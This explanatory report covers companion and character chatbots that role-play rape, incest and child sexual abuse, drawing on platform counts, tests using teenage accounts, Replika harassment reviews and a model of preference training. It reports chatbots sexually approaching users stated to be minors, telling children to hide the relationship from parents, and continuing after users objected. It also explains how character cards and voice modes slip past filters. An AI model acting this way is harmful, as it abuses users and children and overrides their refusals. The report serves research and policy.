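# Companion and Sexual Chatbots That Role-Play Illegal Scenarios: Risks, Safeguards and Regulation

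## Companion and sexual chatbots, and what counts as an illegal scenario

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or sex. It runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of the conversation on these services is role-play, in which the user and chatbot act out a fictional scene turn by turn. Some users ask for scenes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse, and some chatbots write them. Some chatbots also start sexual conversations that the user didn't ask for, sometimes with children.

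Simulated abuse is role-play in which the chatbot helps to act out rape, incest or child sexual abuse at the user's request. The argument is over whether a company should provide it and whether it harms anyone else. Chatbot-initiated abuse is sexual or coercive behaviour that the chatbot begins or continues against the user's wishes, which makes the user the injured party.

*Invisible No More*, a report by a team at Durham and Swansea universities (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), cites British surveys in which around one in three teenagers interact with AI companions on most days. One in three adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year.

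### Four kinds of service

General assistants have by far the most users. OpenAI's ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by March 2026, and people use it for homework, office work, medical worries and much else. McGlynn and colleagues cite an MIT analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, at just over 12 percent of queries. The analysis dates from 2024, and its sample may not represent how people use ChatGPT now.

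A companion app is narrower. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, gives the user a single character, lets the user say what kind of relationship they want, and keeps that character going for months or years. Its user base passed 40 million in 2025, but that figure seems to include everyone who has ever signed up, so the number of active users is presumably much smaller.

On a character platform, users write characters and share them with others. Character.AI, the best-known of these platforms, had an estimated 20 million monthly users in early 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general, who are fighting over what happens to its data, put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

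Operators market the last kind as having few restrictions. Chub AI, which received 11.3 million visits in January 2026, is a library of user-written characters with an openly sexual focus. It is also a character platform, and McGlynn and colleagues classify it as one, but its operator presents it differently to the public. Character.AI's published rules forbid pornography and sexual material involving children, though practice may differ, while Chub AI treats sexual violence as a standard genre and its terms of service provide for minimal control over conversations between user and chatbot.

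### From Replika to the character platforms

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, says it began as a memorial to a friend who died in 2015, whose text messages she turned into a chatbot. Her company, Luka, opened Replika to the public in November 2017. It had two million users by January 2018 and ten million by January 2023. In the free version the chatbot was a friend, but subscribers could make it a partner or spouse instead. About 60 percent of paying users said they had a romantic relationship with it.

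In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing the risk to emotionally vulnerable people and the exposure of minors to sexual conversation. At about the same time, users noticed that their Replikas, which had readily engaged in erotic role-play, now changed the subject when it came up. Replika's developer, Luka, had not announced a change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a reposted Reuters story, describes a man whose three-year relationship with a character he had designed had moved from friendship to romance to sex. He had "married" the character in the app, but one day it began to rebuff him.

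Kuyda confirmed that Replika no longer allowed adult content. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* quotes Kuyda as saying that models had become so powerful that the company did not see how to make the experience both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone". Kuyda also said that Luka had never meant the app for erotic talk. Users struggled to accept this because Luka's own advertisements had promised flirtation and role-play, and they collected the adverts as proof. The company said that only 5 percent of conversations were explicit.

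Users reacted with grief as much as anger. They mourned characters they described as "lobotomized", looked for other services, or demanded that Luka reverse the change. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. Active users are the people who stayed, so the finding describes committed users rather than all ten million who had signed up. These committed users were the ones Luka had to respond to, and in late March the company restored erotic role-play for anyone who had joined before February, but not for newer users.

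By then a different design was spreading through Character.AI, which let users write characters and publish them for strangers to talk to, whereas a Replika user shaped one companion in private. Two former Google engineers had opened a public test version of Character.AI in September 2022, and people downloaded the mobile app more than 1.7 million times within a week of its release in May 2023. By January 2024 about 3.5 million people were visiting the site each day, most of them aged 16 to 30.

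Lawsuits followed. The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after months of intimate conversation with a character filed the first in October 2024. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the company barred under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025, settled that case and several related ones in January 2026, and filed for bankruptcy that October. On 2 December, the company named a buyer for the platform at just over $32 million. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will keep the service running and will not receive under-18 users' accounts, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

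### How a character is made

Luka could remove erotic role-play for all users because it ran the whole service. On a character platform, several parties shape each reply, and it takes some work to identify what each one contributed.

The language model retains nothing between messages. Each time a user writes, the provider's software assembles one long text from the provider's standing instructions, a description of the character, any stored information about earlier conversations, the scene so far, and the new message. The provider is the company or person that offers the chatbot to the public. The model continues this text in the character's voice. On many services, a filter checks each incoming message and outgoing reply.

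| Layer | What it contributes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The ability to write, and the habits of compliance and refusal that came from training | The model's developer, or anyone who modifies a freely downloadable model |
| Provider instructions | Standing rules that apply to every conversation | The provider |
| Character card | Personality, way of speaking, relationship to the user, opening situation | The person who wrote it, on a character platform; mostly the provider, on a companion app |
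| Conversation history | Everything the two sides have written in this scene | User and model together; the provider decides how much of it the model receives |
| Memory | Facts and preferences from earlier conversations | The provider, with some editing by the user on certain services |
| Voice and images | Speech, portraits, generated pictures | The provider, often by way of separate models |
| Filters | Blocks or warnings on particular messages | The provider, the model's developer, both, or nobody |

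The company xAI's instructions for its assistant Grok direct the model to assume good intent and to refuse only when a user clearly intends to do something prohibited. McGlynn and colleagues found that the instructions also place no restriction on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. A user who role-plays a rape between adults on Grok is therefore not circumventing xAI's instructions on fiction.

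Character cards set character platforms apart. A card is a small file that can be moved between services. Somebody can write one on Chub AI and post it to a forum, where a stranger can download it and run it in other software on another company's model. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, documented in 2025 that card authors sometimes advertise which commercial models their characters work with, though this doesn't mean the makers of those models approve. Because cards can be shared this way, an abusive scene may involve a writer, a distributor, a model developer and a platform operator, each of whom can blame the other three.

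A card can also set up an abusive scene before the user types a word, because its description may already include the abuser, the victim and the coercion. The opening message can then be bland, whereas without a card the user has to ask for the scene, which gives the model an explicit request to refuse. McGlynn and colleagues rightly stress that a safeguard that screens the user's messages for bad requests is checking the wrong text if the request is already in the card.

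Safeguards in one layer of a product can also be missing from another. When Character.AI added voice, it did not carry over the extra protections that teenage accounts had in text. A developer's filters normally run in its own service, outside the model. A company that rents the model to build its own product adds its own filters, which may be weaker, or adds none. If the developer has released the model for download, anyone can run it without going through a provider.

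### Four meanings of "illegal scenario"

People who call a role-play illegal may mean any of four things. The story may depict an act that would be a crime in real life (a depicted crime). The words or pictures may themselves be illegal, whoever sees them (unlawful content). The material may be lawful but illegal to give to this user, usually because the user is a child (unlawful supply). Or the scene may target a real person (a real target).

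A reader can tell from the story alone whether it depicts a crime. Whether the content is unlawful depends on the country, whether supplying it is unlawful depends on who the user is, and whether it has a real target depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation. Depicting a crime is also the weakest reason to ban a scene, since every murder mystery does it. Anyone who wants a ban for that reason has to explain how the scene differs from a novel, and the usual answer is that the user takes part and the chatbot responds.

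An adult might ask a chatbot, playing another adult, to act out a rape. This scenario is for the most part "illegal" only in the sense that its plot depicts a serious crime. The story includes no real people, and supplying sexual fiction to adults is generally lawful. Whether the text itself breaks the law varies by country. McGlynn and colleagues think English obscenity and communications offences could cover some role-play of this kind, but that prosecutions are unlikely.

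Consent is complicated, however, because the user has agreed to the scene but the character in it has not. A user who plays the victim may at some point really want to stop, and may say so in the same words the script would use. McGlynn and colleagues write that in immersive role-play on Character.AI, refusal and distress seem to count as part of the story and do not trigger any intervention. They infer this from outside tests and the company's public documents, without access to its internal systems, but the difficulty of telling a real refusal from a scripted one would exist on any service. If the chatbot carries on after the user wants to stop, simulated abuse has become chatbot-initiated abuse, and a transcript might not show when this happened.

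Whether a story about incest between adults depicts a crime depends on the country. English law forbids sex between close adult relatives, while French law does not if both consent. Platforms that prohibit "illegal" sexual content without saying whose law they mean therefore leave it unclear to users and moderators whether such stories are allowed. Many incest scenes also involve a parent and a child, or a character whose age is not given, and the main issue is then whether the scene sexualises a minor.

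Sexual role-play with a fictional minor, meaning an invented character described or presented as under 18, clearly depicts a crime. Investigators have found thousands of such characters. The dispute is over whether the content itself is unlawful, and whether invented text can count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is material that shows or describes the sexual abuse of children. Some countries include invented text in this category, while others limit it to images or to real children. A service that adds generated pictures may therefore break the law where its text alone did not. McGlynn and colleagues also expect that characters will come to imitate identifiable children.

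A character's age can be unclear for innocent reasons. Grok's instructions tell the model that certain words suggesting youth do not necessarily mean under age, which is literally correct, since a nineteen-year-old is an adult. McGlynn and colleagues object that the rule may make the model less likely to detect grooming. The rule keeps the model from treating young adults as children, but it makes the graver mistake of treating children as adults more likely. A character's card may also give one age while the portrait suggests another and the conversation drifts toward a third. Because the definition of a fictional minor covers presentation as well as description, the stated age alone can't settle whether a character is a minor.

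When a minor talks to an adult character, the text can be ordinary erotica that would be lawful almost anywhere between adults. The problem is that the service supplies it to a child. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a service whose chatbot can generate pornography has to check ages. But children often play themselves rather than an invented adult. The story then has an adult making sexual advances to a child played by a real child, and the adult character's age is no defence. Meetali Jain of the Tech Law Justice Project, whom McGlynn and colleagues interviewed, said that conversations with one Character.AI character turned sexual within seconds and that the chatbot returned to sex when users tried to steer away. When that happens to a child, it involves both unlawful supply and abuse initiated by the chatbot.

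In the remaining case, James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for about sixteen years. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025), citing court documents, reported that he impersonated one victim, a university professor, on CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, platforms where users design their own chatbots. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he programmed at least three chatbots with a victim's name, image and personal details. They held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to find her. Court papers quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describe a chatbot that could give out her real home address along with an invitation. Strangers pulled into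 her driveway and parked outside her house.

Almost nothing in those conversations was illegal under the other three meanings. The story was about a grown woman who wanted company, so it depicted no crime. The words were typical of adult chat sites. The people reading them were, as far as anyone has reported, adults. Only the street address would have given a moderator much reason to pause. The chats were wrong only because the woman was real and had not agreed to any of it.

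Prosecutors charged Florence under existing laws with seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* (2025). The child pornography count was unrelated to the chatbots and stemmed from 62 images and four videos found in a search of Florence's home. Besides the chatbots, the cyberstalking campaign used hacked accounts, doctored pictures and 62 online accounts across nearly thirty platforms. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Florence to nine years in prison. Neither company was a defendant, and the case leaves open what a platform owes to a person whom one of its characters impersonates.

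### The Durham–Swansea typology

McGlynn and colleagues instead divide chatbot-related violence against women and girls into four types, according to the part the chatbot played.

In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse without particular prompting. Examples are unwanted sexual messages from companion apps, coercive and grooming behaviour, and Grok's tendency to add nudity to pictures of women when the user had not asked for it. In chatbot-enabled abuse, a user wants to hurt a real person and the chatbot supplies advice, tools or encouragement. This category includes the Massachusetts case and tests in which Grok gave detailed guidance on stalking. Chatbot-simulated abuse is role-play of rape, incest or child sexual abuse that the user begins and the chatbot helps to write. In chatbot-normalising abuse, which is more diffuse, the chatbot agrees with a misogynistic remark, makes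 light of violence, or leaves a derogatory comment unchallenged.

This report covers all of the simulated type. From the driven type, it includes chatbot-initiated abuse, meaning sexual and coercive conduct toward the user in conversation, but not the editing of photographs. It covers the enabled type only where somebody uses a role-play character to target a real person. It treats normalising as a possible effect of the role-play and as another result of a chatbot's readiness to agree.

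The paper acknowledges that its types overlap. A companion app that sends an unprompted notification suggesting role-play is both driving and simulating abuse. The paper avoids the word "role-play" in naming the third type, chatbot-simulated abuse, because "play" makes the conduct sound harmless. But it defines this type as a practice in which "the harm arises through" interactive role-play, and so assumes a harm that a defender of private fantasy would deny. One can use the category without accepting that assumption.

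A focus on women and girls can overlook male users of companion apps. McGlynn and colleagues acknowledge that men and boys are the main users of these apps and so may also be the main targets of chatbots that harass their users. There is also little research on any of the four types. The team reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women, even on a generous reading. Six of the 12 were about Replika alone, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier, before most of the character platforms' growth. The academic literature does not yet show how common each type is, and most of what is known about the platforms comes from journalists, charities and investigators who opened accounts to see for themselves.

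## What investigators have found on the platforms

Most chatbot conversations are private, but anyone can search a character platform's public catalogue and count the characters in it. The largest figures on simulated abuse are therefore counts of characters available to users, not of scenes anyone has acted out.

### Characters on offer

In an early count, published in Fortune magazine in January 2024, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024), *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, found more than 500 scenarios on Chub AI that involved sex with minors, and reported that these were the most popular on the site. Chub AI's founder, who uses a pseudonym, told them that he didn't moderate the text users submitted. He claimed that he "heavily" moderated the pictures that advertised the characters, but the reporters found that these were often sexually explicit, including some of child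 characters.

A year later, Graphika ran a more systematic search for its March 2025 report, *Character Flaws*. Analysts used keywords to search Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters active on 31 January 2025. They found more than 10,000 that were labelled as sexualised minors or that offered sexual role-play involving minors.

Nearly all of the characters presented as sexualised minors that Graphika found on five chatbot platforms were on Chub AI. It found 7,140 characters there labelled as sexualised girls, and about 4,000 labelled as under age and available for scenes of child sexual abuse. Some characters may carry both labels, so the figures may overlap. It found just over 100 on the other four platforms combined. Moderation must explain some of the gap. But Graphika also found that creators disguise characters' ages and use coded language to avoid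 moderators. They have more reason to do this on sites that enforce rules, so a keyword search will miss more characters there than on Chub AI, where creators can label them openly.

Fortune didn't explain how it arrived at 500, so the two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate for Chub AI. Still, different counting methods alone are unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference in a year.

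Graphika's analysts read the cards for the sexualised-minor characters but did not talk to the characters, and a card shows only what its author wanted the chatbot to do. The chat counters that platforms display are better evidence that people use these characters. The Chub AI cards reproduced in Graphika's report had between about 20,000 and 109,000 chats each. One Character.AI character, a fictional trafficked child, had about 20,000, and a JanitorAI character that Graphika placed in the same category had 4.5 million. These counters don't show how many people were involved, since one person can start many chats, and platforms may count chats differently.

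Graphika found that makers of sexual chatbots on Reddit broadly agreed that real minors should stay off adult platforms, but agreed much less about fictional child characters. Some thought sexualising them went too far. On the technology board of the anonymous forum 4chan, hardly anyone seemed to object to sexualised child characters.

In 2026 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung investigated a character on Chub AI, a fictional homeless girl of 13. According to heise online's summary of the investigation, *AI bots as perpetrator software*, users had started almost 17,000 chats with her and given her many good ratings, and the site did not check anyone's age. After the reporters got in touch, Chub AI blocked the character for visitors from Germany but left her available elsewhere. Deleting a character doesn't achieve much either, because users copy and modify each other's character cards,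 and several versions soon reappear. Copying also inflates character counts, since ten near-identical cards count as ten characters.

Chub AI's founder defended the site to Fortune by comparing it to Archive of Our Own, a library of fan fiction. Asked about the site's community, he said he was "disappointed, but unsurprised". Weiss and Sternlicht also asked the founders of six other services about examples of disturbing content, most of it involving minors, and all six said they had safeguards or were planning them. Eight founders, including Chub AI's, said they used or had used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Meta replied that it had developed its models with safety in mind and could revoke a developer's licence, but it gave no example of doing so. OpenAI said it did not allow developers to build tools that exploit children.

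### The catalogue of the largest platform

Chub AI is a specialist site, and its catalogue is a poor guide to what most users of character platforms see. Character.AI is much larger, and the most detailed study of it is *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mainly at New York University, collected the descriptions of 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025. They then analysed 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000, all in English.

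Researchers classed 63 percent of the popular Character.AI characters and 51 percent of the random ones as intimate. Their definition was broad, covering boyfriends and wives but also secret crushes and characters whose description merely called them flirty. The 63 percent therefore measures how common romance is on the platform, not the share of characters that talk about sex. Character.AI was filtering sexual content at the time, though some users got around the filters.

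Kieserman and colleagues found violence in the descriptions of 22 percent of the popular characters and 12 percent of the random ones. These included gangsters and murderers who are no threat to the user, as well as partners who hit the user. In about a quarter of the popular characters' relationships with the user, one had power over the other, as with a boss and an assistant. Both themes are familiar from romantic fiction, and the researchers make that comparison. They also found characters that combined family ties with sexual suggestion or paired an adult with a minor, and coded these as taboo.

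Only 23 percent of the popular descriptions gave an age. Of those, 21 percent included a character between 13 and 17, and 4 percent a character under 13. So roughly one in twenty of all the popular descriptions included a character stated to be between 13 and 17. Many of these characters are probably classmates in school stories, and the figure can't be combined with the 63 percent to estimate how many romantic characters were minors. The team reported one character described as a paedophile to Character.AI, and it was still on the platform several months later.

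The study also shows that people use some characters far more than others. The typical popular character had exchanged 28.8 million messages with users, while the typical randomly sampled character had exchanged 796. The number of abusive characters therefore doesn't show how much people use them, because ten thousand could account for very little conversation, or a handful for a great deal.

All these counts also cover fictional minors much better than other kinds of simulated abuse. Graphika did not search for rape or incest between adults. McGlynn and colleagues found that Character.AI offered users options for both, as well as for sexualised minors, but they did not count the corresponding characters.

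### Images that analysts judged criminal

The characters in these counts consist of text, usually with a picture to advertise them. One site also had AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed. Hardy (2025), in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, writes that IWF analysts acted on 17 reports of these images from the site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. The site offered chatbot characters with which users could simulate sexual scenes with children.

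Sixteen of the 17 reports concerned images of children aged 11 to 13 in Category C, the least severe of the three grades British authorities use. The other report concerned a child who appeared to be between 7 and 10. The image files still contained the prompts used to generate them, which explicitly asked for illegal content, so the images were not generated by accident.

Seventeen reports from one site can't show how common such images are. But the IWF's analysts decide whether an image is criminal under British law, which is a stricter test than a researcher's reading of a character card. They did not assess the conversations that went with the images.

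The German hotline run by the FSM, a self-regulatory body for online media, received 28,598 reports in 2025, according to heise online. Depictions of child sexual abuse made up 58 percent of the reports it found justified, and about 19 percent of those were virtual, a category that covers much more than chatbots.

### Accounts in a child's name

Several organisations had adults pose as teenagers to find out how chatbots behave when talking to a child, which a catalogue can't show.

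*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* is the most detailed of these tests. ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' group, ran it on Character.AI in 2025 with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. They registered the 12-year-old as 13, the platform's minimum age, but told each chatbot she was 12. Posing as each child, they talked for 15 minutes with each of ten characters that matched the child's interests, and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then picked the 26 characters that had made original suggestions and shown curiosity about the user, and talked to each for another 30 to 60 minutes.

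Investigators logged 669 harmful replies in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every five minutes. They classified 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence and self-harm, 58 as mental health risks, and 44 as racism and hate speech.

The sexual category includes flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts and non-sexual touching such as stroking a face. In the most serious cases, an adult character acted out sex with a child who had said they were 14, and another proposed to make money by streaming sex with a 14-year-old. Several characters told the child to keep the relationship from their parents. The total of 296 does not show how many replies were of the most serious kind. Most of these replies came from characters the researchers had selected for being engaging, so the rate may be higher than for a character picked at random.

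The testers sometimes led the chatbots on. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens*, a summary of a Washington Post story, reports that the researchers said they had at times pushed boundaries to see what would happen, and that some chatbots had made sexual advances without prompting. ParentsTogether Action has published the transcripts, so readers can check individual cases. In one, a character playing a 34-year-old teacher sent the tester's 12-year-old persona a notification offering a private lesson, took her to his office, and confessed to romantic thoughts about someone at the school. The tester began to encourage him only after the persona had guessed that he meant her, by having her say she felt the same. In another conversation the tester pushed harder. After the 12-year-old persona and a 21-year-old character had flirted and he had taken off his shirt, she told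 him that she was ready to go further, and he assured her that her age didn't matter.

A tester's leading prompts don't excuse the chatbot's reply, because a real 12-year-old might say the same thing, and an adult who heard it would have a duty to stop. The prompts do affect how often such replies occur. The rate could be lower or higher with ordinary children, who might push less or more often than a researcher.

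In some of these scenes, Character.AI's filters blocked messages in which the chatbot was starting to describe sex, but the romantic conversation continued. After one block, the chatbot urged the child to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private. In another case the filter worked against the child, a 13-year-old, by blocking her answer when a character playing a therapist asked her age.

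Character.AI replied that users had created the celebrity characters in the test and that it had removed them. It pointed to its parental controls and to the stricter version of its model that it provided for minors. It also said its characters were for entertainment and fan fiction, and objected to the word "grooming", arguing that these exchanges do not take place between two people. That objection is fair, since grooming normally implies a person with a plan, but it does not rebut the finding that accounts registered to minors received the messages.

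Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, had reached a similar view of Character.AI a few months earlier. Its *AI Companions Decoded* describes tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, run with mental health specialists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. The testers posed as teenagers, some curious and others deliberately provocative. Egypt Independent reports that a Character.AI chatbot discussed sexual positions with a test account whose stated age was 14. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated the platform's overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised that nobody under 18 should use it. This rating can't be compared with ParentsTogether Action's count of 669, because it is a judgement about the product and not a measure of how often something happened.

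The testers tried Character.AI before and after it introduced parental controls in March 2025 and saw little difference. They also noticed that voice calls did not seem to trigger the content warnings that appeared in text chats, so anyone who tested only text chats would have overestimated how well the platform protected teenagers.

Common Sense Media later used teenage accounts to test Grok on Grok's app and website and on the social network X. It judged every mode it tried, including the companion characters and a setting called Kids Mode, an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

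General assistants did better in its tests, according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025), but they also had lapses. TechCrunch registered a ChatGPT account for a fictional 13-year-old and got sexual content from the chatbot. OpenAI called this a bug and said it was fixing it.

The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots on a larger scale. Its April 2025 story is archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. After hearing that Meta employees were worried about the chatbots, the reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, posing as users of different ages. Both the company's official assistant, Meta AI, and chatbots made by users took part in sexual conversations, and sometimes escalated them, when the user was a minor or the chatbot was playing one. Meta AI did so even in the voices of well-known actors, and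 in one test it used such a voice to make advances to a user who had said she was a 14-year-old girl.

Meta called the tests "contrived" and the cases hypothetical, according to heise online's *Meta AI*, but it added restrictions, including on romantic conversations for minors' accounts. Fortune (2025) also reported that Meta changed the chatbots' behaviour after the story. Meta's objection has some force, since hundreds of staged conversations can't show how often this happens to real teenagers. But they can show that Meta's safeguards for minors did not hold, which was the Journal's main claim.

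Nobody can repeat the Character.AI tests in the same form, because the platform no longer lets under-18s chat with its characters. A new test would mainly show whether the ban keeps children out.

### Conversations that nobody staged

Studying ordinary users' conversations with chatbots would avoid the problem of testers leading the chatbot. The MIT analysis of ChatGPT logs did this for a general assistant, but its figure covers all sexual role-play, with no separate count for simulated abuse.

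Conversations that users make public are one source of evidence on character chatbots. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, studied FlowGPT, a site where people can share chatbots they have customised and their chats with them. In May 2024 the team collected 376 chatbots that were tagged as adult content and had at least 1,000 conversations each. Users had published 307 chats with 160 of these chatbots. The team ran two automatic classifiers on the chats, one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the other a Google moderation tool, to see whether the user or the chatbot had written sexual content.

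| Who wrote sexual content | GPT-4o-mini | Google's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Chatbot only | 22.8% | 16.6% |
| User only | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Both | 41.4% | 27.7% |

Depending on the classifier, only the chatbot produced sexual content in between a sixth and a little under a quarter of the chats. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that some chatbots bring up sex whatever the user intends. They may be right, but these users had chosen a chatbot with an adult tag, and a person can invite a sexual reply without using words a classifier would flag, so the chatbot-only row probably includes many replies that the user was hoping for.

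The chatbot may also have been the first to write sexual content in some of the chats where both sides did. The table doesn't show this because the team merged each side's messages in a chat before classifying them, which lost the order in which they were sent.

A simpler experiment in the same study avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked 279 of the character chatbots, in neutral terms, for examples of what the chatbot and user could do together. Although their creators had tagged these chatbots as adult, only about 25 percent proposed sex outright. Another 33 percent flirted, so more than half were at least flirtatious. A further 38 percent suggested ordinary activities such as watching a film, and most of the rest were cold or hostile.

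The published chats also contain simulated abuse that no investigator asked for. Li and colleagues found insulting user messages in about 12 percent of the chats, and these chats often included scenes of incest, child sexual exploitation or sexual violence, which they did not count separately. Such scenes could be more common across all chats than in the published ones, because users choose what to publish and may well keep a chat private if they acted out a crime in it. They could equally be less common, if users tend to publish their most extreme chats to show them off.

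Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users and found far more frustration about too little sexual content than about too much. A smaller group objected that chatbots kept turning conversations sexual, even in parent-child role-play that the user had meant to be innocent. One user posted a chatbot's description of sexual coercion with a warning for other survivors of assault. Reddit attracts enthusiasts, so these posts are a poor guide to how many users overall want more sexual content or less.

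The largest collection of complaints concerns Replika. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) identified 800 user reviews that they judged to describe sexual harassment by the chatbot. They started with 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023, discarded very short and very long ones, and kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. An OpenAI model picked out 1,040 of these as possibly describing sexual harassment, and the researchers read them all and rejected 240.

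These 800 reviews are about 2 percent of the negative reviews and half a percent of all the reviews the team collected. Neither figure is the share of Replika users who had such an experience, because most users never write a review and those who do are more likely to be angry. On the other hand, the team left out long reviews, which were probably the most detailed, to save money. It also checked only the reviews the model had flagged, so it will have missed any complaints in the rest.

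Users reported a persistent disregard for their boundaries in 177 reviews, or 22 percent of the 800 complaints. Drexel University's press release, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, wrongly states that 22 percent of users experienced this.

Those 177 reviewers wrote that Replika had kept making sexual advances after they objected. Another 106 complained of unwanted sexual pictures or requests for photos of themselves. In 93 reviews, users described sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription, such as a blurred picture they would have to pay to see. In 85 reviews, Replika's controls had failed, and the chatbot had carried on after users voted down its messages, told it to stop, or set it to be a friend or a brother. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

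Nobody can verify these accounts, and about 40 percent are too brief to show what happened. But the reviewers were not testers trying to provoke a reaction, and many describe the same few problems. Their accounts are better evidence of chatbot-initiated abuse than the FlowGPT chats, because the reviewers say they didn't want it.

The timing of the complaints also fits changes that Luka made to the app. Complaints became more common after September 2022, when Replika began to send erotic selfies, at first only from female characters. They peaked at just under 3 percent of a month's reviews that December, when Luka extended the feature to male characters. (The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023, so the year must be 2022.) Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in February 2023. Namvarpour and colleagues can't prove that the restriction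 caused the fall, but the press was covering Replika's sexual behaviour heavily at the time, which would normally increase complaints.

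## Pleasing the user: why a chatbot goes along

A language model continues the text it receives, and in role-play that text is an unfinished scene. Suppose a character card describes a violent husband, and the user's last message has his wife reaching for the front door. The most likely continuation is that he stops her. The model can write this without being trained to please people, because the novels and scripts it learned from continue such scenes in much the same way and rarely interrupt them to offer help.

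Companion services build on this tendency with character cards. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can instead train the model further on a role, which makes the character more faithful but takes too much data and computing for ordinary users. The researchers wrote prompts for characters modelled on 500 popular ones from Character.AI and ran them on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Of the 102 participants, all of whom had used role-play companions before, 93 said the experience was at least as good as they had expected. This suggests that a general-purpose model with a good character card can make a convincing companion.

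Deng and colleagues hold that a chatbot should never put staying in character above the user's safety. Learning to predict text doesn't give a model that priority, so a developer has to add it. Much depends on the next stage of training, which uses people's opinions of the model's replies.

### Training on what people prefer

In this stage, an annotator or user typically sees two replies to the same message, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will prefer:

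P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a person prefers A, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The logistic function σ (sigma), σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is one point ahead, and 95 percent if A is three points ahead.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well, usually with a restraint that stops it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be:

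π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In this formula, y is a possible reply, π₀(y) is the probability that the model would have given it before this training, and π(y) is the probability afterwards. The reply's score is r(y), and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every possible reply and scaling the results to add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the restraint. The larger it is, the less the scores move the model away from its original probabilities. Real training only approximates this formula.

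The scores can turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually continues. In an invented example, a role-play has reached a point where the provider's rules prohibit continuing. Before preference training, the model continues 40 percent of the time and refuses 60 percent of the time. Users like the scene, so continuing scores one point more than refusing, and β is 0.5. Continuing then has a weight of 0.4 × e², or about 2.96, and refusing has a weight of 0.6. The trained model therefore continues with probability 2.96/3.56, or about 83 percent of the time.

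Now the developer deducts three points from any reply that continues a prohibited scene. Continuing then scores two points less than refusing. Its weight drops to 0.4 × e⁻⁴, or about 0.007, and the model continues only about 1 percent of the time. The developer has changed only what the training rewards, and the users' preference is the same as before. Deducting one point would only cancel out that preference and leave the model where it started, at 40 percent.

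A character card can change this calculation. Suppose a card sets up the scene so firmly that the model would have continued 95 percent of the time before preference training. If the scores stay the same, the three-point deduction lowers the rate only to about 26 percent. A developer who tested the penalty on plain requests could think it sufficient and then find it fails on a character platform.

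### Approval against safety

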